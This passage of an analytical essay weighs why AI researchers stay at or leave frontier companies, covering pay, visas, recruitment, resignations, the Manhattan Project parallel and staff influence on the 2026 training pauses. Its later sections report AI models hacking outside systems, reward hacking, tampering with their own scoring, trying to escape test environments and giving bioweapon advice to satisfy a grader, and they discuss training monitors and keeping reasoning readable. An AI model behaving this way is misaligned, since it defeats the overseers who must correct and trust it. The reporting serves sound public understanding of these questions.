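A stock market listing affects this decision differently from vesting because it makes shares easier to sell. A researcher with shares in a private company can be rich on paper and still unable to pay for several years of independent work. Anthropic let ordinary employees sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. For an employee with an average holding, those portions are worth $4.4 million and $15.4 million. Employees who resign keep their vested shares, so the second date isn't a direct reason to stay, though some may want the cash before they leave.

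Anthropic's listing may therefore make it easier for worried staff to leave. Palazzolo raised that possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began, but that was little more than two weeks ago. Staff at OpenAI may have more reason to wait, because the company reportedly planned to list in 2026 but had not done so when Anthropic did.

Immigration rules matter more to some researchers than shares do. Many work in America on H-1B visas, which depend on a sponsoring employer, so they may be less free to leave than American colleagues with far less money. If they leave a job, they generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Someone partway through an application for permanent residence may also have to repeat some of it. These rules make it much harder to resign on principle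 before deciding what to do next, or to work independently. They don't tie a researcher to frontier AI, because a university or an ordinary software company can also sponsor a visa.

### How companies describe their purpose to recruits

OpenAI says its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". In October 2026, it began testing a "mission interview" in which candidates discuss how they would contribute to that goal. The company told Forlini that there was no right answer and it welcomed scepticism. The trial started with the marketing and human resources teams, so it can't yet have influenced which researchers OpenAI hires.

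Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, said at the 2015 Royal Society conference that its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then "use it to solve everything else". He hoped that artificial scientists would help with climate change, disease and poverty. This mission appeals to curiosity and to the benefits of AI, and neither step is about danger. DeepMind was much smaller then, and may well have changed its message to recruits since.

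Anthropic puts far more emphasis on danger. It warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the Huxiu article, Anthropic holds a separate culture interview that covers candidates' views on AI risk, and people who mention only superficial product risks struggle to pass it. The person who scores this interview can veto a candidate who passed every technical round. One applicant told Axios that Anthropic had asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

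A warning that AI could kill everyone can attract researchers, because helping to prevent that would matter more than almost anything else they could do. Whether they should do it at Anthropic depends on whether a careful company improves the outcome. People who fear AI but doubt that it does will tend not to apply, while those who believe it join. A company that recruits this way will end up with staff who are both unusually worried about AI and unusually convinced that they should work there, so their agreement is weak evidence that a careful company improves the outcome.

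Amodei openly uses Anthropic's reputation in recruitment. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, quotes him saying that many recruits joined because of "some responsible or positive practice X". He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. This is one way his race to the top could work. But the same reputation helps Anthropic hire people who make its models more powerful. Coxon moved there partly because of its reputation for safety, and then worked on pretraining.

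### What people's own accounts can show

People in the industry mention money mostly when discussing other people's motives. Coxon said OpenAI had many more people who were there just for the money, and Axios reports that Amodei has questioned whether Anthropic's newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Carlsmith is an exception, since he said he valued the security and freedom his own shares could give him.

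Candidates have a reason not to be so frank. One applicant wrote anonymously that they had told Anthropic they would not be happy if its stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at top AI companies. Interviews that reward people for caring about the mission may select those who do, but other candidates also learn what to say, and even sincere people can be wrong about their own motives.

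High pay doesn't prove that researchers choose their jobs for the money. A researcher choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic would be rich at both, so pay may explain why they work in frontier AI but not which company they chose. Huxiu reports that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. They may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, or expected its shares to rise faster. To judge how much money matters to a researcher, one would need to know what their next-best job would pay.

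What people do when their circumstances change is better evidence:

| Event | If pay decides | If curiosity decides | If mission decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large block of shares vests | Resignations rise soon afterwards | Little change | Little change |
| A less careful rival offers twice the pay | They move | They move if its research is more interesting | They refuse |
| The company moves them to useful safety work on older models at the same pay | They stay | They object or leave | They accept |
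| The company weakens a safety promise | They stay | They stay | More of them leave |

OpenAI could run the first test with its own records, because it hired people under three different vesting rules in 2025. If pay kept people from leaving, resignations should have risen after 12 months among those with the original cliff and after six months among those with the shorter one, with no such jump among people hired after December. The rule changes were unrelated to how worried employees were, so this would be fairly good evidence about pay, provided the groups were otherwise similar. But a jump at the cliff would show only that money affects when people leave, since someone who waits six weeks for half a million dollars and then resigns was not staying for money in the long run.

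The reported resignations can't settle the matter. Axios noted that researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) names Joe Benton and Josh Engels as two more who left for independent safety research the week Coxon resigned. A useful comparison would need the vesting dates of everyone who left and of similarly worried colleagues who stayed.

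## The case for refusing or leaving

Critics of frontier companies question whether people should stay, even if pay and curiosity explain why they do. The critics claim that nobody has the right to impose a serious chance of death on everyone else without their consent, that skilled work brings the danger closer, and that people who stay make the public think the danger can't be real.

### Whether anyone may take part

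The earlier objection about consent also applies to the argument that a researcher who refuses would simply be replaced. If people have a right not to be exposed to a serious risk without their consent, a researcher who helps create that risk wrongs them, even if someone else would have done the same work. 80,000 Hours used much the same reasoning when it said that shooting someone isn't all right just because a hitman is waiting to do it.

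But one worker's share of the risk may be too small for this argument to apply. In the earlier worked example, 5,000 workers together added one percentage point to the risk of extinction, so on average each adds a 1 in 500,000 chance of death for every person alive. That is roughly the risk of driving a few hundred miles, and drivers routinely endanger pedestrians without asking them. To condemn the researcher, a critic has to say either that a tiny risk is serious when imposed on eight billion people, or that each worker is responsible for the whole project's risk. The first claim is plausible, since that tiny risk amounts to 16,000 expected deaths. The second is close to the principle about groups that Parfit proposed and later gave up.

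Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it soon. Their view removes most of the case for a careful company, which is that it would be safer than its competitors. If superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it, a careful company is hardly safer, and any speed it adds to the race only does harm. This argument is weaker for someone who puts the risk at 10%.

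The claim that skilled work brings the danger closer applies most clearly to people who train new models. Critics who want safety staff to leave too have to argue that safety work also helps companies move faster. David Robinson's former job at OpenAI shows how it could. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches. Such a report can expose a danger, but it can also reassure customers and regulators enough for a launch to go ahead.

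### Getting used to the risk

Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the judgement of people inside the companies. In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that staff have grown used to odds that would horrify other engineers, and compare this to the history of anaesthesia. By the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 patients, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Anaesthetists apparently thought this was good by the standards of medicine and saw each death as unavoidable. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and deaths fell about a hundredfold.

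The example shows how badly a profession can misjudge a danger its members deal with every day. It also gives some support to those who stay, because anaesthetists solved the problem themselves. But they could do so because they had a long record of individual deaths to learn from, and nobody could learn from an extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives don't feel what they say about the danger. They quote one who said, before starting a leading AI company, that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there will be great companies". They find no grief, horror or desperate wish to prevent the disaster in that remark. They admit that they are guessing about other people's minds, and their guess fits the remark much better than it fits Hubinger's or Marks's posts.

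### What staying tells the public

Yudkowsky and Soares have met many people who doubt that scientists and executives who give such high odds of extinction can be serious. Their doubt is understandable, because people judge a warning partly by what the person giving it does. An employee who says AI could kill everyone and then goes back to building it makes the warning easier to dismiss. Resigning should be more convincing, because it usually means giving something up.

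But resigning rarely gets this much attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with earlier ones. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril" and drew about a million views. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped, because the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also warns that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, so its reach isn't evidence that it is true.

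Coxon also had support from Hubinger and Marks, who had not resigned. They could confirm what Anthropic's staff believed because they still worked there, so staying hardly discredited them. The warning seems to have worked best when someone resigned and colleagues inside the company backed him up.

### Why others have left

Many of those who explain why they left complain about things a company could change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, believed the company was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

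Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He argued in an Atlantic essay that the company's culture was broken and that AI needed the rigour of a nuclear power plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He wrote that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

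Other researchers who left were more worried about the speed of the whole industry. When Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI, he called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone and that "we might be running out of time" to prevent it. He had left in July, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026), and wrote this six days after Coxon's thread, so the thread may have made it easier for him to speak but can't have prompted him to leave.

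### Four versions of the demand

People who object to this work disagree about what staff should do:

| Position | What a capability researcher should do | What a safety researcher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should work at these companies | Leave | Leave |
| Nobody should do capability work | Leave or change jobs | Stay if the work is useful |
| Safety staff may stay if they speak openly | Leave or change jobs | Stay, and say publicly what they believe |
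| Staff should bargain together | Stay for now and demand different conditions | The same |

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks nobody should work at these companies. A reader of her *Selling out to AI companies is bad* argues that almost everyone who joins a company expects to influence colleagues more than colleagues influence them, and they can't all be right. That is a reason to be wary even for people who disagree with Elmore. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* also advises against joining. It argues that the important test is whether a company can notice that its safety efforts are failing and stop scaling up, that every major company fails this test, and that people who join probably will too. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which urges staff to quit, tells them they could easily find other jobs, though perhaps for less pay.

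Todd and MacAskill advise people to avoid careers that directly cause significant harm. If capability work causes such harm, the narrower rule against doing it follows from their advice. Some people in effective altruism are glad to have safety researchers inside the companies but think that making frontier models more powerful is extremely destructive. The rule is hard to apply where capability and safety work overlap.

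Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe mainly demand openness. In a post about the scaling policies that companies had begun to adopt in 2023, they describe people who privately think all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly support milder measures so that companies and politicians will keep listening to them. Leahy and Gabe call this lying for personal gain. They want safety teams to say publicly that a sane world would stop this progress, and that if it continues, there is more than a 10% chance that everyone will die.

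Several readers objected. One pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Another suspected that many of the people accused simply don't believe that all progress should stop. But a third reader gave an example that is harder to excuse. Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked him about that remark in May 2023, he talked about jobs. Pressed again, he said only that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

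Hubinger and Marks met much of this demand in September 2026 and kept their jobs, but it may be harder to meet at other companies. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Under this demand, safety researchers have to leave if their company won't let them speak openly.

Coxon's appeal is closest to the last position in the table. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to "call for different conditions". The idea is that threatening to leave can achieve more than leaving, because researchers keep their access if the company gives in. Anthropic's stock market listing may have made such threats more believable, because many of its employees no longer need a salary.

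How many people would have to take part depends on who they are. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes his attempt to stop Google from selling AI to the US military without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten people who were very hard to replace might be enough. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner left. He was protesting military use rather than extinction risk, but the same reasoning about who has leverage would apply.

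### Joseph Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He had realised in 1939 that such a weapon might be possible, and at first tried to put it out of his mind. He later explained, according to The Independent, that he feared someone would build it, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur". He eventually joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one.

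In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", which the Nuclear Museum excerpts in *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat writes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat was shocked but kept working for months. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls that he was unhappy about it but couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up their bomb project long before, and he asked to leave. Holdren says in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb.

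Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. From conversations before and long after his departure, he gathered several reasons why they stayed:

| What Rotblat heard | Closest reason in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| They wanted to see whether the theory worked, and would debate the bomb's use after the test | Scientific curiosity, and "not yet" |
| A quick end to the war with Japan would save American lives | AI could save lives by curing diseases |
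| Taking a stand alone would damage their careers | Unvested shares, visas and future jobs |
| Others should decide how to use their work | Executives and governments should set the limits |

Colleagues who were troubled by the question most often gave him curiosity as their reason. But he thought these colleagues were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to leave the decision to others. He gives no numbers, and he was writing 40 years later about people he had disagreed with.

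Some of his colleagues had come to the project to beat Germany, and when that reason disappeared they stayed to defeat Japan. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about AI researchers who now cite China as their reason. They say people did not give that reason when OpenAI began. A new reason can still be a good one, but a researcher who has changed reasons could ask whether the new one would have persuaded them to take the job.

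Today's researchers can't simply follow Rotblat's example, because their competitors haven't given up. His experience is still a warning to people who justify their work by a rival's progress, since the Allies kept working on the bomb long after Germany had stopped. Rotblat's colleagues were building a weapon for use against other people, whereas a researcher who fears extinction would expect to die along with everyone else. That should make career worries a weaker reason to stay.

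Rotblat's departure did little to slow the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. It wasn't a public protest either. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy, and although Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, he still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. He moved into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the nuclear danger. In 1995 he and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Even so, he had written in 1985 that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

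### Access, influence and who leaves first

The usual reply is that people who leave lose whatever influence they had. In a discussion titled *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, one reader said that even if the company had gone off the rails, it would surely be better to have more safety-conscious people there. Another answered that those who quit must have considered this, and found their decision to leave anyway "quite alarming".

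Researchers who have little influence inside a company give up little influence by leaving. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was already discouraging research on the risks, and Turner's campaign didn't stop Google's deal. Leaving can also bring influence elsewhere. Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the US senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. That is more political attention than most employees could win by arguing inside a company, though it may not lead to legislation. Most people who leave get far less attention, and they also lose access to unreleased models, which matters most for safety researchers.

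The more cautious people may also leave first. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are very worried about extinction, and 100 of those 200 resign. If one in ten of their replacements is equally worried, the share of worried researchers falls from 20% to 11%. That would be a serious loss if the people who left had been shaping the company's decisions, but it would matter much less if they had only been making its models more powerful, because a worried pretraining researcher speeds up the race as much as an unworried one.

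OpenAI's recent history is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it. The Next Web reports that the company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, its AGI Readiness team that October when Miles Brundage resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The resignations may have left safety work without defenders. But Leike said OpenAI was already neglecting safety when he left, which would mean that safety researchers lost influence before they resigned.

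Coxon's critics complained instead that he offered neither evidence nor a plan. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objects that Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no leader who should step down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to lead to terrible policy. Forlini is more sympathetic, and thinks Coxon's lack of detail may make it easier for other researchers to speak without feeling they must prove everything.

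The complaint about evidence is fair, since Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. The complaint that he lacked a plan is only partly fair, because he proposed a joint slowdown and raised the possibility of a temporary ban, though he didn't explain how to negotiate or enforce either. But someone can have good reason to stop doing dangerous work before anyone knows how to make everyone else stop, just as an engineer can refuse to approve an unsafe bridge without designing a better one.

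## Whether concerned staff change what their companies do

Most worried researchers who stay hope to make their company safer than it would be without them, so the case for staying depends on how well they succeed. Some press executives to change course, as Coxon urged his former colleagues to do. Others do safety work, and Carlsmith thinks such a job can be worthwhile even if the company as a whole does harm.

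### What counts as influence

Companies often announce safety measures that cost them little or that they would have taken anyway. A decision is good evidence of staff influence if it meets three conditions:

- It cost the company money, time or a competitive advantage.
- Staff concern helped to cause it, so that without this concern the company would have done less or acted later.
- It lasted, even once it had become inconvenient.

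"Staff" here means people below the top executives. When Amodei or Pachocki calls for a slowdown, that is a leader changing his mind, though colleagues may have persuaded him.

This standard will miss some influence. If managers never propose a reckless launch because they know their researchers would object, outsiders will not see the effect. Observers can also easily give staff too much credit, since employees and executives often react to the same alarming event.

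### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over the four years. Safety researchers wanted enough chips to study the problem seriously, and the promise looked like an expensive concession to them.

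OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the 20%.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI's total computing power had tripled every year, the entire promised amount would have been less than 1% of the total after three years.

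ChatGPT's success had created enormous demand for chips, so OpenAI's leaders may have valued the research and still put customers first. But a promise of computing power is useful only if the company keeps it when other teams want the same chips. The evidence that OpenAI fell short of its promise is fairly strong, since Leike's public complaint fits what the anonymous sources said, but outsiders can't tell by how much without OpenAI's own figures.

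### The letter that brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

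Staff got more of what they wanted in this case than in any other discussed here, and the result has lasted three years. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, so the letter was not the only cause of his return, but the company could hardly have operated without nine-tenths of its employees.

The staff, though, wanted their chief executive back and the company kept intact. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter did not make the company more cautious, and it weakened a board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

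Staff had leverage in that case because nearly all of them signed, they threatened to leave, and another employer had jobs ready for them. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 were only about 4% of staff at the three companies Trask counted, and they made no threats.

### The training pauses of 2026

After their models broke into outside systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training. The order of events helps show how much staff influenced these decisions.

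| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Altman says the attack has forced OpenAI to pause training; employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, an unreleased model, because of its hacking ability |
| 14 August | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary |
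| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a model significantly more powerful than Astra |
| 31 August | Anthropic reveals that it paused some training for several weeks |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The pauses were costly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, as well as "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and reports experts' estimates that the computing power for investigating the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 came to about $16 million a day, so the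 lost time probably cost more than the computing power.

The July letter can't have caused OpenAI's first pause. Altman was already attributing a pause to the attack on the day the letter came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Some people in the industry nevertheless credited the letter with the pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story".

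OpenAI also had to follow its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework required the company to slow down if a model might have "critical" hacking abilities. Safety staff may well have helped write that rule, in which case they influenced the pause years in advance. OpenAI faced political pressure too, and TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had affected the decision.

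The best argument that staff influenced OpenAI is that the company feared losing them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its former head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, had both recently left. Freedman's view is plausible, but he is an outsider, and nobody has published internal messages that show executives weighing this risk.

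Anthropic's pause is harder to dismiss as publicity, because a company that wanted credit for stopping would hardly have waited until the end of August to mention it. The pause covered riskier reinforcement learning tasks, and Anthropic must have been planning it or already carrying it out when it said that its most capable models needed no pause. Anthropic told Axios that it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It could have paused for that reason without any pressure from staff, though staff presumably found many of the problems.

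Neither pause lasted long. Anthropic had resumed most of the training by the time it revealed the pause, and OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing its own. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Two days later, according to Nolan, OpenAI began training the more powerful model. That may have been a different run at an earlier stage of training, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, but the two-week pause hadn't changed the company's direction.

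The new safeguards may prove more durable. OpenAI now monitors far more of its models' activity during training, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. When the monitoring system raises an urgent alert, the safety, security and research teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The framework behind the pause is less secure, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting it just as models reach its highest thresholds.

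Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions by each company.

Even a successful campaign may do too little good to justify capability work. In the earlier worked example, taking a capability job for five years led to about 2,300 expected deaths, and delaying superintelligence by a year lowered the risk of extinction by a fifth of a percentage point, which would save 16 million lives in expectation. A two-week delay would save about 610,000. If the July letter had caused such a delay, and its 1,224 early signatories shared the credit equally, each would have saved about 500 lives. A capability researcher would need nearly five such successes in five years to offset the expected deaths from the job. OpenAI paused only part of its training, and the letter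 deserves at most part of the credit, so the researcher would need many more. Safety researchers have much less harm to offset if their work doesn't speed up development.

### What followed from the July letter

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter's request for pacing tools within hours, but this didn't commit them to slowing down unless others did. It is also unclear whether staff were leading their executives. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and Anthropic had called on 4 June, nearly eight weeks earlier, for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios.

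The letter may still have shown worried staff how many people agreed with them. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said, in a comment collected by thezvi, that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. But signing the letter did not commit anyone to stop looking for such improvements.

Any effect the letter had on government policy is hard to separate from the effect of the attack, which would have alarmed officials anyway. On 8 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. Later that month, the two countries agreed to set up their channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel is a small part of what the signatories wanted, and there is no evidence that they caused the agreement.

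The companies' own proposals came later. Amodei's plan for compulsory waits between models would burden Anthropic if it became law, and OpenAI's proposed limits might burden OpenAI. Employees may have influenced both, but Amodei and Pachocki had each publicly explained their own reasons for worrying. Lobbying records would be better evidence of staff influence than endorsements. For example, if OpenAI had dropped its opposition to mandatory outside audits after its staff signed the letter, it would have moved in the direction they wanted despite the burden on the company.

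### A dispute over readable reasoning

Safety researchers also want to keep reading models' reasoning, the tool Pachocki called extremely important, but this can conflict with making models cheaper to run. In September 2026, Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that OpenAI had built Astra partly with a method called recurrent depth.

An ordinary reasoning model writes out each step as text and uses that text to produce the next step. A model with recurrent depth passes its intermediate results through the same part of the network several times without turning them into words. Studies have found that this can match an ordinary model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power, but people can't understand the unwritten steps.

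Adler wrote that, if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that the company had limited its use of the method so that Astra's reasoning stayed readable. If so, OpenAI gave up some efficiency to preserve a safety tool, which is the kind of trade-off that worried staff hope to bring about. But the main source for this is Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his account doesn't show who argued for the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo worried that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

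### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had been working across companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

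In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, and said they feared that its communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that Korbak said the reason given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

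OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called them a response to a breach of trust but did not say what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule because they thought METR needed the information, and OpenAI may have punished them more harshly than it otherwise would have because the information was embarrassing. There is good evidence that the dispute was about dealings with an outside evaluator, but very little about whether the researchers did anything wrong.

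Whatever the reason, the dismissals probably make other staff more cautious. Someone who stays in order to warn outsiders now has to consider that OpenAI might call the warning a breach of trust. But OpenAI has given outside evaluators serious access. METR says that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities.

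### Whether safety research makes AI safer or easier to sell

Researchers can also reduce the danger without persuading executives. The best-documented recent example is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, the company noticed that a model in training had started reward hacking, which means getting high scores without properly doing the task. For example, the model wrote notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the model to reward hack.

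By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. That April it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new features.

To see what would happen without such checks, researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, it tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly.

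This is good evidence that removing flawed tasks prevents some dangerous behaviour. The benefit is probably smaller in normal training, though, because the researchers picked out flawed tasks, which a normal run would mix with many sound ones. The checks also failed to prevent the summer's incidents, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its automated warnings.

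The April freeze comes closest to meeting the standard for influence. It was expensive, it was prompted by problems that staff had found, and it led to stricter rules for every new training task. But a model that cheats is also a worse product, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix the problem. Anthropic also doesn't say in its account whether anyone senior had wanted to carry on.

The clearest example on the other side is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large. Later that year, OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT, whose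 success greatly intensified the race.

The method also made models somewhat more truthful, so it did more than help sales. But no one has learned from it how to control a system that people can't reliably judge, and its largest effect so far has probably been to make AI useful enough to attract hundreds of billions of dollars.

Alignment is now a selling point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned". Customers who want reliable models give companies a reason to fund some safety research, but mainly research whose results customers can see. Companies have much less reason to fund research on whether a future model might behave well only while people are watching.

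### What would change a fair reader's mind

Internal messages could show that executives had planned to continue a training run, paused it after researchers objected, and kept it paused while a competitor gained ground. One well-documented case like that would be much stronger evidence for staying than any of the pauses so far. If messages instead showed that OpenAI's leaders had settled the length of the pause before hearing from staff, the July letter would deserve almost no credit for the pause.

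OpenAI said it would gather more evidence of alignment before starting its largest planned run. An outside evaluator could check whether it did so or went ahead as soon as a rival released something better. Evaluators could also compare how each company responded to its own break-ins. Meta also had a break-in, but far fewer of its employees signed the July letter. If Meta changed much less than OpenAI or Anthropic after a similar incident, staff pressure would look more important, though differences between the incidents could also explain the result.

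OpenAI's account of the three dismissals would be much more convincing if the researchers sent METR trade secrets it didn't need. If they sent only information that their managers had approved or that METR needed for its investigation, worried staff would have good reason to doubt that OpenAI will tolerate the openness that makes it useful for them to stay.

An independent team could test the effect of safety research by repeating Anthropic's experiment with a realistic mixture of training tasks, training one model with the checks and one without. If the unchecked model behaved almost as well, the month-long freeze probably did little for safety. If only the unchecked model tried to break out, the people who insisted on checking would have made a dangerous system safer, at least at today's level of ability.

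## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A researcher can overestimate how much good they do inside a company and still be honest about why they stay. Many outsiders doubt both the estimate and the honesty. Worried researchers may mean what they say, in which case they would leave if their reasons stopped being true. They may be justifying themselves, with a real fear of extinction but a willingness to stay even if those reasons stopped being true. Or the professed fear may be marketing, because AI sounds more valuable if it is powerful enough to end the world.

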